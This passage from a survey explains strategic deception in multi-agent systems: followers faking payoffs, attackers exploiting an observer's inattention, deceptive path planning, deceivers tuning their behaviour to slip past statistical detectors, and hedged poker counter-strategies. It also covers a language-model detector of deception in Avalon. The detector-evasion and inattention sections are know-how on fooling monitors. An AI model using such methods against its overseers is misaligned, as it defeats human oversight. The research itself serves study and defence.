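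Suppose the follower acts as if Right were worth 0.99. It plays Left only when the leader plays Top at most 1% of the time. Once the leader learns this, it commits to playing Top 1% of the time. The leader's earnings fall to 0.01 and the follower's rise to 0.99. To mislead the leader, the follower has to refuse to play Left while the leader is still experimenting, even when Left would earn more. If the leader tried an even mix, for example, the follower would play Right and earn 0.1, when Left would have earned 0.5. Birmpas and colleagues count only what the follower earns after the leader has settled on a strategy, so their results leave out this loss.

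A follower can provably bring about any outcome that gives a learning leader at least its minimax value, and can efficiently compute the false payoffs needed to do so. This deception can therefore leave the leader with only its minimax value, though in a zero-sum game the leader could not expect more even without deception.

The follower can deceive the leader without knowing which learning algorithm it uses, as long as the leader learns from the follower's responses and then commits to the best strategy against them. The responses must be consistent with some set of payoffs, or the leader might spot the deception. The follower also needs to know the leader's payoffs. If the leader in the example also earned 0.5 from Top against Right, the same pretence would lead it to play Top every time, and the follower would earn 0.1, the same as by being honest.

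### Moving where the observer isn't looking

*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, October 2025) studies an observer that has to choose which of its sensors to use at each step. The observer prioritizes the information that would most affect its decisions, given what it expects its opponent to do. It is uncertain about the opponent's position rather than the opponent's goal. The deceiver benefits from an expectation the observer already has, so it doesn't need to create a false impression first.

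In the main example, a defender moves along the top row of an 11 × 11 grid while an attacker approaches from the bottom. The attacker tries to reach the top row as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can measure the attacker's horizontal or vertical position, but not both. At equilibrium, the attacker makes its sideways moves late, when the defender has no time to respond, so the defender rarely checks the horizontal position early on.

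An attacker who knows this can move sideways early. In the experiment, the defender's average score was −0.958 when the attacker behaved as expected and −2.876 when it exploited the defender's inattention. With full information and equilibrium play on both sides, the score would have been −0.894. Even when the defender checked the horizontal position and got an accurate reading, it often dismissed the reading as sensor noise because its model of the attacker made the true position seem unlikely.

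Karabag and colleagues prove that an attacker using their method never does worse, on average, than it would at equilibrium with full information. The proof assumes the attacker knows the defender's sensor readings and the policy the defender expects, which together reveal how the defender will act. An attacker that is wrong about either loses this guarantee. It might, for example, move sideways early while the defender is watching, which would give the defender time to follow.

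### When the deceiver is wrong about the observer

Ornik and Topcu distinguish three things a deceiver may not know: what the observer currently believes, how it updates its beliefs, and how those beliefs affect the deceiver's reward. In their grid, a deceiver that could not see the observer's belief earned less than one that could, but still far more than an honest agent. When the deceiver knew only that the observer's chance of updating was between 0.05 and 0.2 per step, and planned for the worst case, its average reward fell from about 3.9 points to 3.5. Uncertainty about the size of the reward had a similar effect.

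A deceiver that confidently assumed the observer had a 0.1 chance of updating lost little if the true chance was within about 0.1 of that, but could lose much more if the error was larger. The corridor example suggests why. If the observer updates with probability *p*, the policy in the table earns an average of 5(1 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*) points a step. It is the best policy for every *p* below one half, so a small error about *p* doesn't change what the deceiver should do. Above one half, the observer infers the goal so quickly that the policy loses points, and the deceiver should stay away from its goal.

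An observer that learns from one journey to the next is a more serious problem for the deceiver. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested deceivers over 400 journeys on maps with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network that first learned from honest paths. On each journey it guessed the goal from roughly the first half of the path, then learned from the full path and the true goal.

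The ambiguity model worked well at first, because the observer had little experience of deceptive paths. But the model kept taking nearly the same route to a given goal, and the observer learned where that route led. DEAM also lost its effect over time. An agent that adjusted its policy after every journey did too, because each adjustment was a response to an observer that had since improved.

Cao and colleagues' own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, also adjusts its policy after each journey. After every second journey, it revises the policy from which these adjustments start, based on how the observer has been learning. This kept the observer's estimated probability of the real goal lower than any other method did, but made paths slightly longer. When pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, capture rates rose with experience for every method, but most slowly for this one.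 The method needs the observer's probabilities after each journey, which few real adversaries would reveal.

A deceiver can at least check whether its model of the observer still fits. Li and colleagues' robot uses a standard statistical test to compare the observer's actual moves with the ones it predicted. In their trial, the observer acted as predicted for four steps and then began to act at random, and the test detected the change at the seventh step. The change was easy to detect because the robot had predicted a single action in each situation, so any other action contradicted the model.

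## Opponents that reason one step further, and how to detect them

Most of the deceivers described so far had to be given their victim's learning rule or discover it by trial. A deceiver can also work out this rule by simulating the victim's reasoning, which requires modelling an agent that models its own opponents.

### Nested opponent models

In Alon and colleagues' numbering, an agent of depth −1 does not model other agents and reacts to events according to its own preferences. An agent of depth 0 assumes that its opponent has depth −1 and infers the opponent's preferences from its actions. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its opponent has depth 0, so it also estimates what the opponent believes about it and how each of its actions would change that belief. In general, an agent of depth *k* models opponents of depth *k* − 1 and plays a best response to them.

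*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) turns this idea into a planning method, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP). The agent's uncertainty covers both the state of the world and the opponent's model of it. No agent can read or alter another's model directly, so a deceiver can change a victim's beliefs only through what the victim observes. The computation required grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers ten models at each level, planning at depth 3 means solving on the order of 1,000 separate problems.

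An agent that always assumes its opponent reasons exactly one level below it will misread simpler opponents, because it attributes strategy to them that they don't have. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a more flexible agent that responds to a mixture of the levels below its own.

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, measured the benefit of reasoning one step further than an opponent. In a soccer game on a small grid, the opponent used Bayes' rule to predict which policy its rival would play, then chose the best reply from six policies of its own. A rival using the same method won 49.8% of games, while one that simulated the opponent's prediction won 99.8% without bait. This deeper agent also kept a forecast for simpler opponents and relied on it when its win rate fell. Against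 an opponent that switched at random between fixed policies, it won 98.2% of games, compared with 99.4% for the simpler method, so the extra depth lost it about one game in a hundred.

### What a shallower agent cannot know

Alon and colleagues argue that a shallower agent is formally incapable of inferring a deeper agent's intentions. Suppose an agent of depth *k* faces a deceiver of depth *k* + 1, which chooses its actions by simulating the agent, including the agent's list of possible opponents. To add the deceiver to that list, the agent would need a model of the deceiver that contained a complete model of the agent, including the list, and so on without end. The agent therefore assigns the deceiver's true type a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise.

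This argument shows that the agent cannot represent the deceiver's reasoning, but the agent may still be able to predict the deceiver's actions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude only that such agents "could fail to predict the strategy of a more sophisticated opponent", a difficulty they compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Their framework also allows types that do not reason at all, such as a simple machine with a few internal states, and one of these could match a deceiver's actions exactly without explaining them. For example, if a deceiver always opens with a generous offer and then becomes stingy, a victim can add "generous, then stingy" to its list of possible opponent types without knowing why anyone would play that way.

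The problem returns if the deceiver learns about the addition, because it can then search for behaviour that the victim still misreads even with the longer list. Whether it finds any that benefits it depends on the game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also cite Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem as a reason to expect that approximately optimal play is achievable, but they leave open whether the theorem applies to their agents. Even if it does, long-run convergence would do little to help a victim in a short match.

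### Twelve rounds of the ultimatum game

In each round of the ultimatum game, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Alon and colleagues simulated twelve rounds between the same two players.

The receiver has depth 0 and knows three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two start with an offer close to zero and raise it each time the receiver refuses, until they reach a limit. One of these two wants to keep more than 0.1 of the money and the other more than 0.5. The receiver can get higher offers from these two by refusing early ones, but it has no reason to refuse a random sender.

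The deceiver is a sender of depth 1 that aims to keep the same minimum of 0.1 or 0.5. It gets the receiver to accept low offers by passing as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two bargaining types would almost never make. If each of them would open with 0.5 once in 200 matches, and a random sender does so once in 11, a receiver that started with equal probabilities for the three types would assign a 90% probability to the sender being random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

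The deceiver with the lower minimum kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the one with the higher minimum kept 70% more. The receiver's expectations were wrong throughout the match, but it continued to believe that the sender was random.

The belief survived because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. Twelve identical low offers have the same probability as any other particular sequence, about 3 in 10 trillion, so no offer counts strongly against this type. Yet the offers can be very unusual as a group. A random sender would offer 0.2 or less in all eleven rounds after the first only about once in 1.6 million matches. Bayes' rule still favours this type, because the opening offer is even less likely under the other two.

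### Buyers who feign preferences and sellers who discount them

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* that a deeper modeller can learn to discount misleading behaviour. They simulated a market with one buyer and one seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. Its payoff is the value it places on the fruit minus the distance it walked. The seller sees this choice and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices.

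Suppose the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9, and the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8. If we ignore the slight randomness in the simulated choices, the two strategies work out as follows.

| | Honest buyer | Deceptive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit eaten first | Orange | Apple |
| Payoff from eating it | 9 − 8 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| What a trusting seller infers | The orange is worth at least 8 to the buyer | The apple is worth at least 2 to the buyer |
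| Price of the orange | Just under 8 | About 5 |
| Payoff from buying the orange | About 1 | About 4 |
| Total | About 2 | About 3 |

The deceptive buyer loses 2 points at first and gains 3 later. In the simulation, a buyer of depth 1 always took the apple when it was very close, however little it valued apples. It also bluffed less conspicuously at other distances. With the apple 7 steps away, a buyer with no model of the seller takes it if its value is above 7, but the deceptive buyer took it only if the value was above about 7.5, which made the seller underestimate how much the buyer liked apples.

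A seller of depth 2 expects this deception. When the nearby fruit is so close that a deceptive buyer would always take it, the seller learns nothing from that choice and prices the two fruits equally. If the buyer walks past the nearby fruit to reach the distant one, the seller treats this as strong evidence of a real preference. A buyer of depth 3 can still bluff slightly when the two fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise has almost no room to deceive. In this game at least, each further level of reasoning helps less than the one before.

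The sceptical seller needs more computation to protect itself, and it discards useful information when the buyer is naive. It also needs to know how the deceiver reasons. A modeller that lacks the computation for extra depth, or doesn't know how much depth it would need, can still check whether its existing models fit what it observes.

### Rejecting a model without having a better one

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that a modeller that has settled on one opponent type has only discarded the others, so it must still compare that type directly with the opponent's behaviour. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, do this with a statistical test that needs no alternative model.

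In one example, an opponent chooses among three actions and the modeller's predictions change every round. One scoring rule divides the probability that the model gave to the actual move by the highest probability it gave to any move.

| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Opponent's action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
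| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The model allowed all of these actions, so no single round disproves it. But the average score is 0.47. An opponent that followed the model would average 0.81 and would score 0.47 or lower only about 3 times in 1,000. A modeller that rejects a model when this chance falls below 1% would reject this one after five rounds. For longer and more complicated matches, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimate the range of normal scores by repeatedly simulating the model. They suggest that a modeller could switch to a conservative policy if it keeps rejecting its model.

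In tests of 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, the opponent's action probabilities varied from step to step but did not depend on the other player. Most versions of the method were right nearly all the time. The exception was a version that compared only how often each action occurred overall. It usually failed to reject wrong models because, over a long enough period, all of these opponents used each action about equally often.

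The results were less consistent against opponents that reacted to the other player. No test of past behaviour can reject a wrong model that differs from the opponent only in situations that never arise. When the modeller acted at random, more of the opponent's behaviour was exposed and detection improved considerably, but some wrong models still passed. A deceiver can exploit this by behaving normally until a rare situation arises.

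### Three checks on each known type

Alon and colleagues add a detector of this kind to a nested model and call the combination ℵ-IPOMDP. The Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ) stands for opponents outside the model. The detector follows these steps each round.

1. It checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of each known type. For a type that draws every action independently from fixed probabilities, it compares the observed frequency of each action with the expected one. The difference must be no more than a fraction δ of the expected frequency.
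2. For a type whose actions depend on earlier rounds, it uses a compression test instead. It simulates many matches against this type and compresses each sequence of actions with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The observed sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.
3. It compares the modeller's total reward so far with the totals from simulated matches. The real total must lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles.
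4. It permanently rules out any type that fails a check, on the assumption that an opponent cannot change type during a match.
5. When it has ruled out every type, the modeller stops using its opponent model and switches to a fallback policy.

The frequency test needs a generous tolerance at first. A sender in the ultimatum game has eleven possible offers, so in twelve rounds it must repeat at least one. That offer then has a frequency of at least 17%, compared with an expected 9%. A strict test would therefore reject every random sender. Alon and colleagues vary the tolerance with the number of rounds played.

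The compression test would catch a sender that kept repeating a low offer, because the sequence would compress far more than a random one. The reward check measures the harm directly. A deceiver might find low offers varied enough to pass as random, but the receiver would still notice that it was earning too little. Yang and colleagues rely on reward alone. Their agent concludes that it faces an unknown policy when its recent win rate falls below a threshold they set at 70%.

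### Leaving the model

After an alarm, Yang and colleagues' agent studies the new opponent and learns a best response. They assume that the opponent will not change its policy during this period, so a deceiver could deceive the agent a second time by playing one way while the agent learns and another way afterwards. Alon and colleagues' modeller doesn't try to understand its opponent, and its fallback depends on the game.

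In a zero-sum game, the fallback is a conservative policy. Alon and colleagues demonstrate it with a two-player game in which one player picks a row and the other a column. The players play one of two versions of the game for twelve rounds, and in the case considered here, only the row player knows which version it is. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end. The table gives the row player's gain, which is the column player's loss.

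| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Version 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Version 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Version 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A straightforward row player chooses the top row in version 1 and the bottom row in version 2. A column player of depth 0 can therefore infer the version and choose the column in which it loses nothing. A row player of depth 1 exploits this inference by opening with the bottom row in version 1. The column player then wrongly infers version 2, chooses Left and loses 4.

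A column player of depth 2 recognises the bluff, chooses Right while the row player is on the bottom row, and wins 2 points a round. The row player has no model of such an opponent, so without the frequency test it attributes the surprising moves to chance. With the test, it notices that the moves do not fit any opponent it knows and switches to the top row, which can never lose in version 1. The column player's best reply is then Middle, and both players get zero. The row player does not recover its earlier losses, so the frequency test alone does not make its play safe over the whole match.

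In the ultimatum game, the receiver's fallback is to refuse every remaining offer, a form of permanent retaliation that game theorists call a grim trigger. The receiver loses whatever it would have accepted, but the sender is also left with nothing, so a sender that can foresee the alarm has a reason to avoid it.

The threat works in the simulation because the sender knows that the receiver will carry it out automatically. A receiver that could reconsider would earn more by accepting a small offer than by refusing it, and if the sender expected it to accept, the threat would not work.

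### How the deceiver adapts

Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know exactly how the detector works and simulate it in advance. Both deceptive senders still posed as random, but had to do so more convincingly. The reward check stopped them from making only low offers, and the compression test made them vary the amounts. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's was more than 40% lower than without the detector.

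The deceivers kept up the pretence for as long as it benefited them, then made offers that set off the alarm and ended the exchange. Alon and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

The reward check explains much of the change. A random sender's twelve offers add up to 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. For a receiver that accepts every offer, the 30th percentile is therefore about 5.4 units. A deceiver must give away at least that much, or 0.45 per round, to pass the check to the end with ω at 0.3. The sender that wants to keep at least 0.5 could then gain only 0.05 per round, while the one with the lower minimum could still gain 0.45.

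### Choosing the thresholds

Alon and colleagues tested every combination of five values of δ and five of ω against a truly random sender and both deceptive ones. They report 50 runs per setting in the text but 20 in the caption to the results. Higher values of either parameter make the detector stricter.

Strict settings did the most obvious harm when the sender really was random. The receiver mistook ordinary variation for deception and refused all further offers. A random sender cannot respond to refusals, so the threat of refusal achieved nothing and the receiver lost half a unit in every remaining round.

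The sender with the higher minimum took part only when the settings were lenient. Under stricter settings, the offers it would have had to make were not worthwhile, so the detector deterred it and the receiver earned almost nothing. The sender with the lower minimum was more flexible. Some settings left the receiver about as well off as without a detector, while others cut its reward by more than half. No setting was best against all three senders.

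A narrower gap between the two players' earnings is a poor measure of success by itself, because the receiver can end up with a fairer share of much less money. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the result is more equitable but may be less lucrative.

The definition of the reward check shows why a good setting is hard to find. The table covers only this check, at the end of the twelve rounds, for a receiver that accepts every offer.

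| ω | Chance that a truly random sender fails | Least a deceiver can give away and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | More than half | About 5.4 units |
| 0.1 | Nearly 20% | About 4.6 units |
| 0.01 | About 2% | About 3.5 units |

The real detector repeats its checks every round and never readmits a type that has failed, so its false-alarm rate is higher than these figures. In its basic form, it also raises an alarm when the receiver earns more than expected. Alon and colleagues mention that one could limit this check to low rewards, which would roughly halve its false alarms without lowering how much a deceiver has to give away. They also suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, so that a few odd moves would not end the relationship.

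### Can a deceiver exploit the detector too?

The simulated senders learned to get around the detector, but passing its reward check limited what they could take. They had to leave the victim with roughly what the imitated type would have given it. A deceiver that knows the thresholds can take all of the victim's reward above the permitted minimum, but it cannot take more without risking an alarm, so this protection does not depend on keeping the detector secret.

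The protection this gives depends on the list of types. If one of them normally leaves the modeller with very little, a deceiver can imitate that type and take nearly everything while the modeller's rewards look normal for that type. The check also doesn't work until the modeller can see its rewards, as in the row and column game, where it had to rely on the opponent's actions. Retaliation can only deter a deceiver that still has something to gain from future rounds.

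An opponent could also set off the alarm on purpose. In a zero-sum game this gains it little beyond no longer being exploited, because the modeller's conservative policy still guarantees the minimax value from then on. In a game like the ultimatum game, a false alarm can make both sides lose everything they would have earned from cooperating.

A modeller could respond to an alarm by reasoning more deeply instead of retaliating. Alon and colleagues mention this option but warn that it could lead to a resource-intensive arms race, and that a deceiver could manipulate the learning process.

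### Detecting deception in conversation

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the deeper-reasoning approach with language models. They describe a deceiver as reasoning one step beyond its target, and train a detector to infer what each player wants it to believe and why. They use a simplified version of Avalon, a game in which three good players try to identify two evil ones from their votes, mission results and statements. The training data come from 225 games and include written examples of how an investigator on the good side might reason.

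The best detector, a trained version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, named exactly the right pair in 18 of 25 new games. The untrained model got 12 with the same prompt, and guessing would average about 4. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, but a difference of two games out of 25 means little.

In 20 games between humans, the same detector identified the right pair 35% of the time. The untrained model scored 20% with the same prompt but 40% with a different one, so training did not clearly improve the final verdict. Training did make the round-by-round suspicions more accurate, raising a combined measure of missed and false accusations from 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect.

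This detector solves an easier problem than Alon and colleagues' does. It is given that exactly two players are evil and only has to identify them, so the correct pair is always among its hypotheses. Saad and colleagues have not tested it outside Avalon. The evil players in their data also could not adapt to it, because other language models had written their lines before the detector's training began.

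## Responses that hedge against a wrong model

The detector that Alon and colleagues propose acts only after an opponent's behaviour becomes suspicious, and by then the modeller may have lost a lot. A hedged response allows for a wrong model from the start, so it limits the loss in every game, even when the modeller suspects nothing.

### Restricted Nash response

In 2004, McCracken and Bowling suggested that a modeller should decide the most it is willing to lose per game, ε, and then play whichever strategy within that limit earns the most against the model. Their method needed too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling found a practical way to reach the same strategies. They solve a modified game that begins with a random draw. With probability *p*, the opponent has to follow the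 model. Otherwise, it can play whatever hurts the modeller most. The modeller does not see the draw, so it needs one strategy for both cases. Its equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response.

Suppose the model in rock-paper-scissors predicts that the opponent always throws rock.

| Value of *p* | Restricted Nash response | Average payoff if the model is right | Average payoff in the worst case |
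|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

In the modified game, the middle strategy earns *p* × 2/3 − (1 − *p*) × 1/3 = *p* − 1/3, which is better than the even mix when *p* is above 1/3. Always playing paper earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is better still when *p* is above 2/3.

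The middle strategy replaces scissors with paper. Against rock, this turns losses into wins, so the modeller gains 2/3 of a point a round and risks only 1/3. Replacing rock with paper as well only turns ties into wins, which adds 1/3 to the gain and 2/3 to the risk. If the modeller instead chose at random between the even mix and pure paper, with odds that kept the risk at 1/3, it would gain only 1/3, half as much as with the middle strategy.

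No strategy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response. The response maximises *p* times its payoff against the model plus (1 − *p*) times its worst-case payoff. A strategy that earned more against the model, with a worst case at least as good, would have a higher total, which is impossible.

The value of *p* also links the risk to the gain. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the minimax value in both halves of the modified game, so the restricted Nash response must do at least as well overall. It follows that

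exploitability ≤ gain against the model × *p* / (1 − *p*).

In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) prove a version of this bound for large games, with extra terms for approximation errors.

Under the bound, the deceiver loses the full gain in every game while it plays the bait and the modeller exploits it. After the switch, it wins back at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much per game. With *p* at 0.1, the deceiver can recover its losses only if the modeller takes at least nine times as long to correct itself as the deceiver spent losing. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a deceiver facing the middle strategy loses 2/3 of a point per round of bait and later wins 1/3 per round, so it profits overall only if the correction takes more than twice as long as its losing period.

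A deceiver can still gain against a modeller that hedges. It loses nothing by playing bait before the modeller reacts, and after the switch it can win up to ε in every game. A restricted Nash response is therefore safe over a whole match only if the modeller also limits its total risk.

### Hedged and unhedged responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em against seven existing programs. They built a model of each program from its play, typically over 5 million hands, and computed a best response to each model. They then computed restricted Nash responses to the same programs, choosing *p* so that a perfect opponent could win no more than about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 in these units. The table gives winnings in the same units for four of the seven targets. The "worst other result" is the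 lowest score against the remaining six programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Target | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response against target | Best response, worst other result | Restricted Nash response against target | Restricted Nash response, worst other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
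| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |

Hedging barely reduced winnings against S1399, whose weaknesses were small. Against A60 and A80, two failed experimental programs with very large weaknesses, hedging gave up nearly three quarters of the possible winnings, but the hedged responses still won about six or seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program did. Across all eight opponents, the hedged responses averaged between 43 and 78, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program and between −148 and 3 for the best responses.

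None of the other programs tried to exploit these responses, so a deceiver could win more than the worst results in the table show. The limit of 100 is the relevant figure for a deceiver, but Johanson and colleagues calculated it in a simplified version of the game with 6.45 billion states, and they note that exploitability in the full game may differ.

A program that learned during each 1,000-hand match which of four hedged responses to use also played two competition entrants that had not been modelled. It won more against them than the near-equilibrium program did. It did poorly when it chose among four best responses instead.

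### Setting confidence at each decision

A restricted Nash response uses one value of *p* for the whole model, although the modeller usually knows much more about some of its opponent's decisions than others. In poker, it sees many opening bets but few responses to a third raise on the last round. Where it has no data, it has to guess. Johanson and Bowling assumed that the opponent would call in such cases. As a result, when they had observed fewer than 100,000 games, raising *p* made the response more exploitable and also reduced its winnings from the real opponent.

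Their data-biased response sets the confidence separately at each decision point *I*, meaning each situation that looks the same to the player who has to act. In the modified game, the opponent takes action *a* with probability

*c*(*I*) × (the model's probability of *a*) + (1 − *c*(*I*)) × (the opponent's free choice of probability for *a*).

The confidence *c*(*I*) depends on *n*, the number of times the modeller has seen the opponent act at that point. One version rises in equal steps to a maximum, *P*max, at ten observations. Another is

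*c*(*I*) = *P*max × *n* / (*s* + *n*).

With *s* = 1 and *P*max = 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. Where the modeller has no observations, its confidence is zero and it plans for the opponent's most damaging play.

The second formula has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian modeller starts with prior beliefs, which act like imaginary observations. With *P*max = 1, the formula gives the strategy with the best guaranteed result over all priors in a standard family that are worth at most *s* observations per decision point. It therefore protects against a bad initial guess when data are scarce.

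Johanson and Bowling tested the method on a hold'em program that played slightly too aggressively. A perfect response in their simplified game could beat this program by only 28 thousandths of a bet per game. The version with ten equal steps was useful with 100 to 1 million observed games. With 100 or 1,000 games it gained very little, but it also became only marginally more exploitable when *P*max was below 1. It also worked with records of the program playing against itself. Those records were useless for a restricted Nash response because they left too many situations unobserved.

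A version that gave full confidence after a single observation performed worse as *P*max rose. Much of the benefit therefore came from placing less confidence in small samples, as well as from removing guesses about unseen situations.

### Whether a deceiver can buy confidence

These confidence formulas measure how much data the modeller has, so a deceiver can raise the confidence by supplying data. In the Kuhn poker example described earlier, the deceiver creates a false image by never bluffing with the jack. If the modeller sees every card, the deceiver needs about 30 hands to show ten jacks and reach full confidence at that decision. Even a perfect response to the false image earns the modeller only 1/18 of a chip per hand more than equilibrium play, so the deceiver loses at most 1.7 chips over these hands. After the switch, the deceiver gains 1/6 of a chip per hand and recovers the loss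 in ten hands.

The confidence also stays high after the switch, because the number of observations never falls. The modeller trusts a record of ten passes and ten bluffs with the jack as much as a record of twenty passes, although the first may combine two different styles. New data still change the estimate, but only slowly after a long run of bait. *P*max is then the only limit on how far the modeller trusts the record. If *P*max is 1 and the deceiver has supplied enough data everywhere, the data-biased response becomes an ordinary best response.

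Keeping separate counts for each decision makes some deception expensive. Vexbot pools data from different betting sequences, but a data-biased response gains no confidence about a rare, high-stakes decision from what happened in low-stakes ones, so the deceiver has to play the bait in the high-stakes decision too.

Counting an opponent's actions is harder when folded hands hide its cards. Johanson and Bowling's records showed both players' cards in every game. Ganzfried points out that without this information, a modeller cannot simply keep a count for each of the opponent's decision points, because it may not know which one the opponent was at. If the modeller counts only the hands that reach a showdown, the deceiver can partly control which hands are counted.

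A modeller that has been deceived into trusting a false model can still limit how much it loses by acting on it. The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) does this by checking each response before using it. It looks for betting frequencies that clearly differ from equilibrium, builds a cautious model from them, and computes a restricted response. It then calculates the perfect reply to that response and uses the response only if the reply would win no more than a fixed amount. This check does not use the opponent model, so a false model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss above that amount.

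In Leduc hold'em the exploitability limit was 0.15 chips per hand, and every response the program used stayed within it. Choosing at random between equilibrium play and a best response, with the same model and the same value of *p*, had an exploitability of 2.04. The program also won 6.2 times as much from 24 imperfect opponents as a rule that waited for strong evidence and then exploited fully. Its main drawback against honest opponents is that it is slow to exploit them. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before it had enough data to confirm a weakness.

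The check requires a full search for the perfect reply, which is feasible only in fairly small games. The budget also applies to each hand separately, so a deceiver could in principle win 0.15 chips on every hand, or 120 chips in an 800-hand match.

In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead give their program an allowance for the whole session. Every departure from a fixed strategy uses some of it, and when none is left, the program returns to that strategy for good. It also returns to the fixed strategy when the opponent's recent actions differ too much from the earlier record. The program estimates whether exploiting a weakness now is worth more than saving the allowance for later. In Leduc, this let it take 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that did not consider the future. The allowance measures how far the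 program's action probabilities move, which is only an indirect measure of how much it can lose.

### Hedging during play

A restricted Nash response is a strategy for the whole game, so the modeller has to solve the game again whenever its model changes. Strong poker programs avoid doing this during a match by preparing a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and computing a better one only for the part of the game they have reached, called a subgame. In 2022, Liu, Wu and colleagues added opponent modelling to this approach with Safe Exploitation Search, described in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*.

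The opponent model supplies only the estimated probability of each hand the opponent might hold on reaching the subgame. From there, the search assumes that the opponent will play perfectly. For each possible hand, it calculates how much a new strategy would improve on the blueprint, measured by how much less a perfect opponent could earn with that hand. It then maximises

α × (average improvement, weighted by the estimated hand probabilities) + (1 − α) × (smallest improvement for any hand).

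Suppose the opponent has either a weak or a strong hand, and the model gives the weak hand a probability of 80%. A new strategy would improve the modeller's result by 3 chips against the weak hand and worsen it by 1 chip against the strong hand. The average improvement is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, and the smallest is −1. With a weight of α on the average and 1 − α on the smallest, the total is positive if α is above about 0.31, and the search would select the new strategy over the blueprint. A deceiver who held the strong hand but had feigned weakness would then gain 1 chip.

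Liu and colleagues prove that the new strategy's exploitability is at most

*E* + 2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α).

Here *E* is the exploitability of the equilibrium strategy for a player who must follow the blueprint outside the searched subgames, Δ measures the error in the blueprint's values, and τ is the largest relative difference between the model's probability for a hand and its equilibrium probability. The bound holds only if (2τ + 1)α is below 1. When α is 0.3, it fails if the model's probability for any hand is more than about 2.2 times the equilibrium probability. A deceiver can cause this by feigning an extreme style, so the guarantee can fail when the modeller most needs it. A second theorem gives a minimum for the modeller's earnings, and this minimum falls as the estimated hand probabilities become less accurate.

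In experiments, Safe Exploitation Search was less fragile than the bound suggests. Liu and colleagues compared it with a search version of the restricted Nash response, which also relied on the model's predictions of future actions. As they raised the weight on the model from 0 to 1, exploitability grew 33-fold for the restricted version but less than doubled for Safe Exploitation Search. With a small error in the model, the restricted version lost to the opponent it was modelling at weights of 0.7 and 1, while Safe Exploitation Search still won.

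In return, the method forgoes much of what it could win against honest opponents. Milec and colleagues found that in Leduc poker it won only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy for each opponent. It cannot exploit anyone in a game without hidden information, because there are no hidden hands to estimate.

### Safety relative to the blueprint

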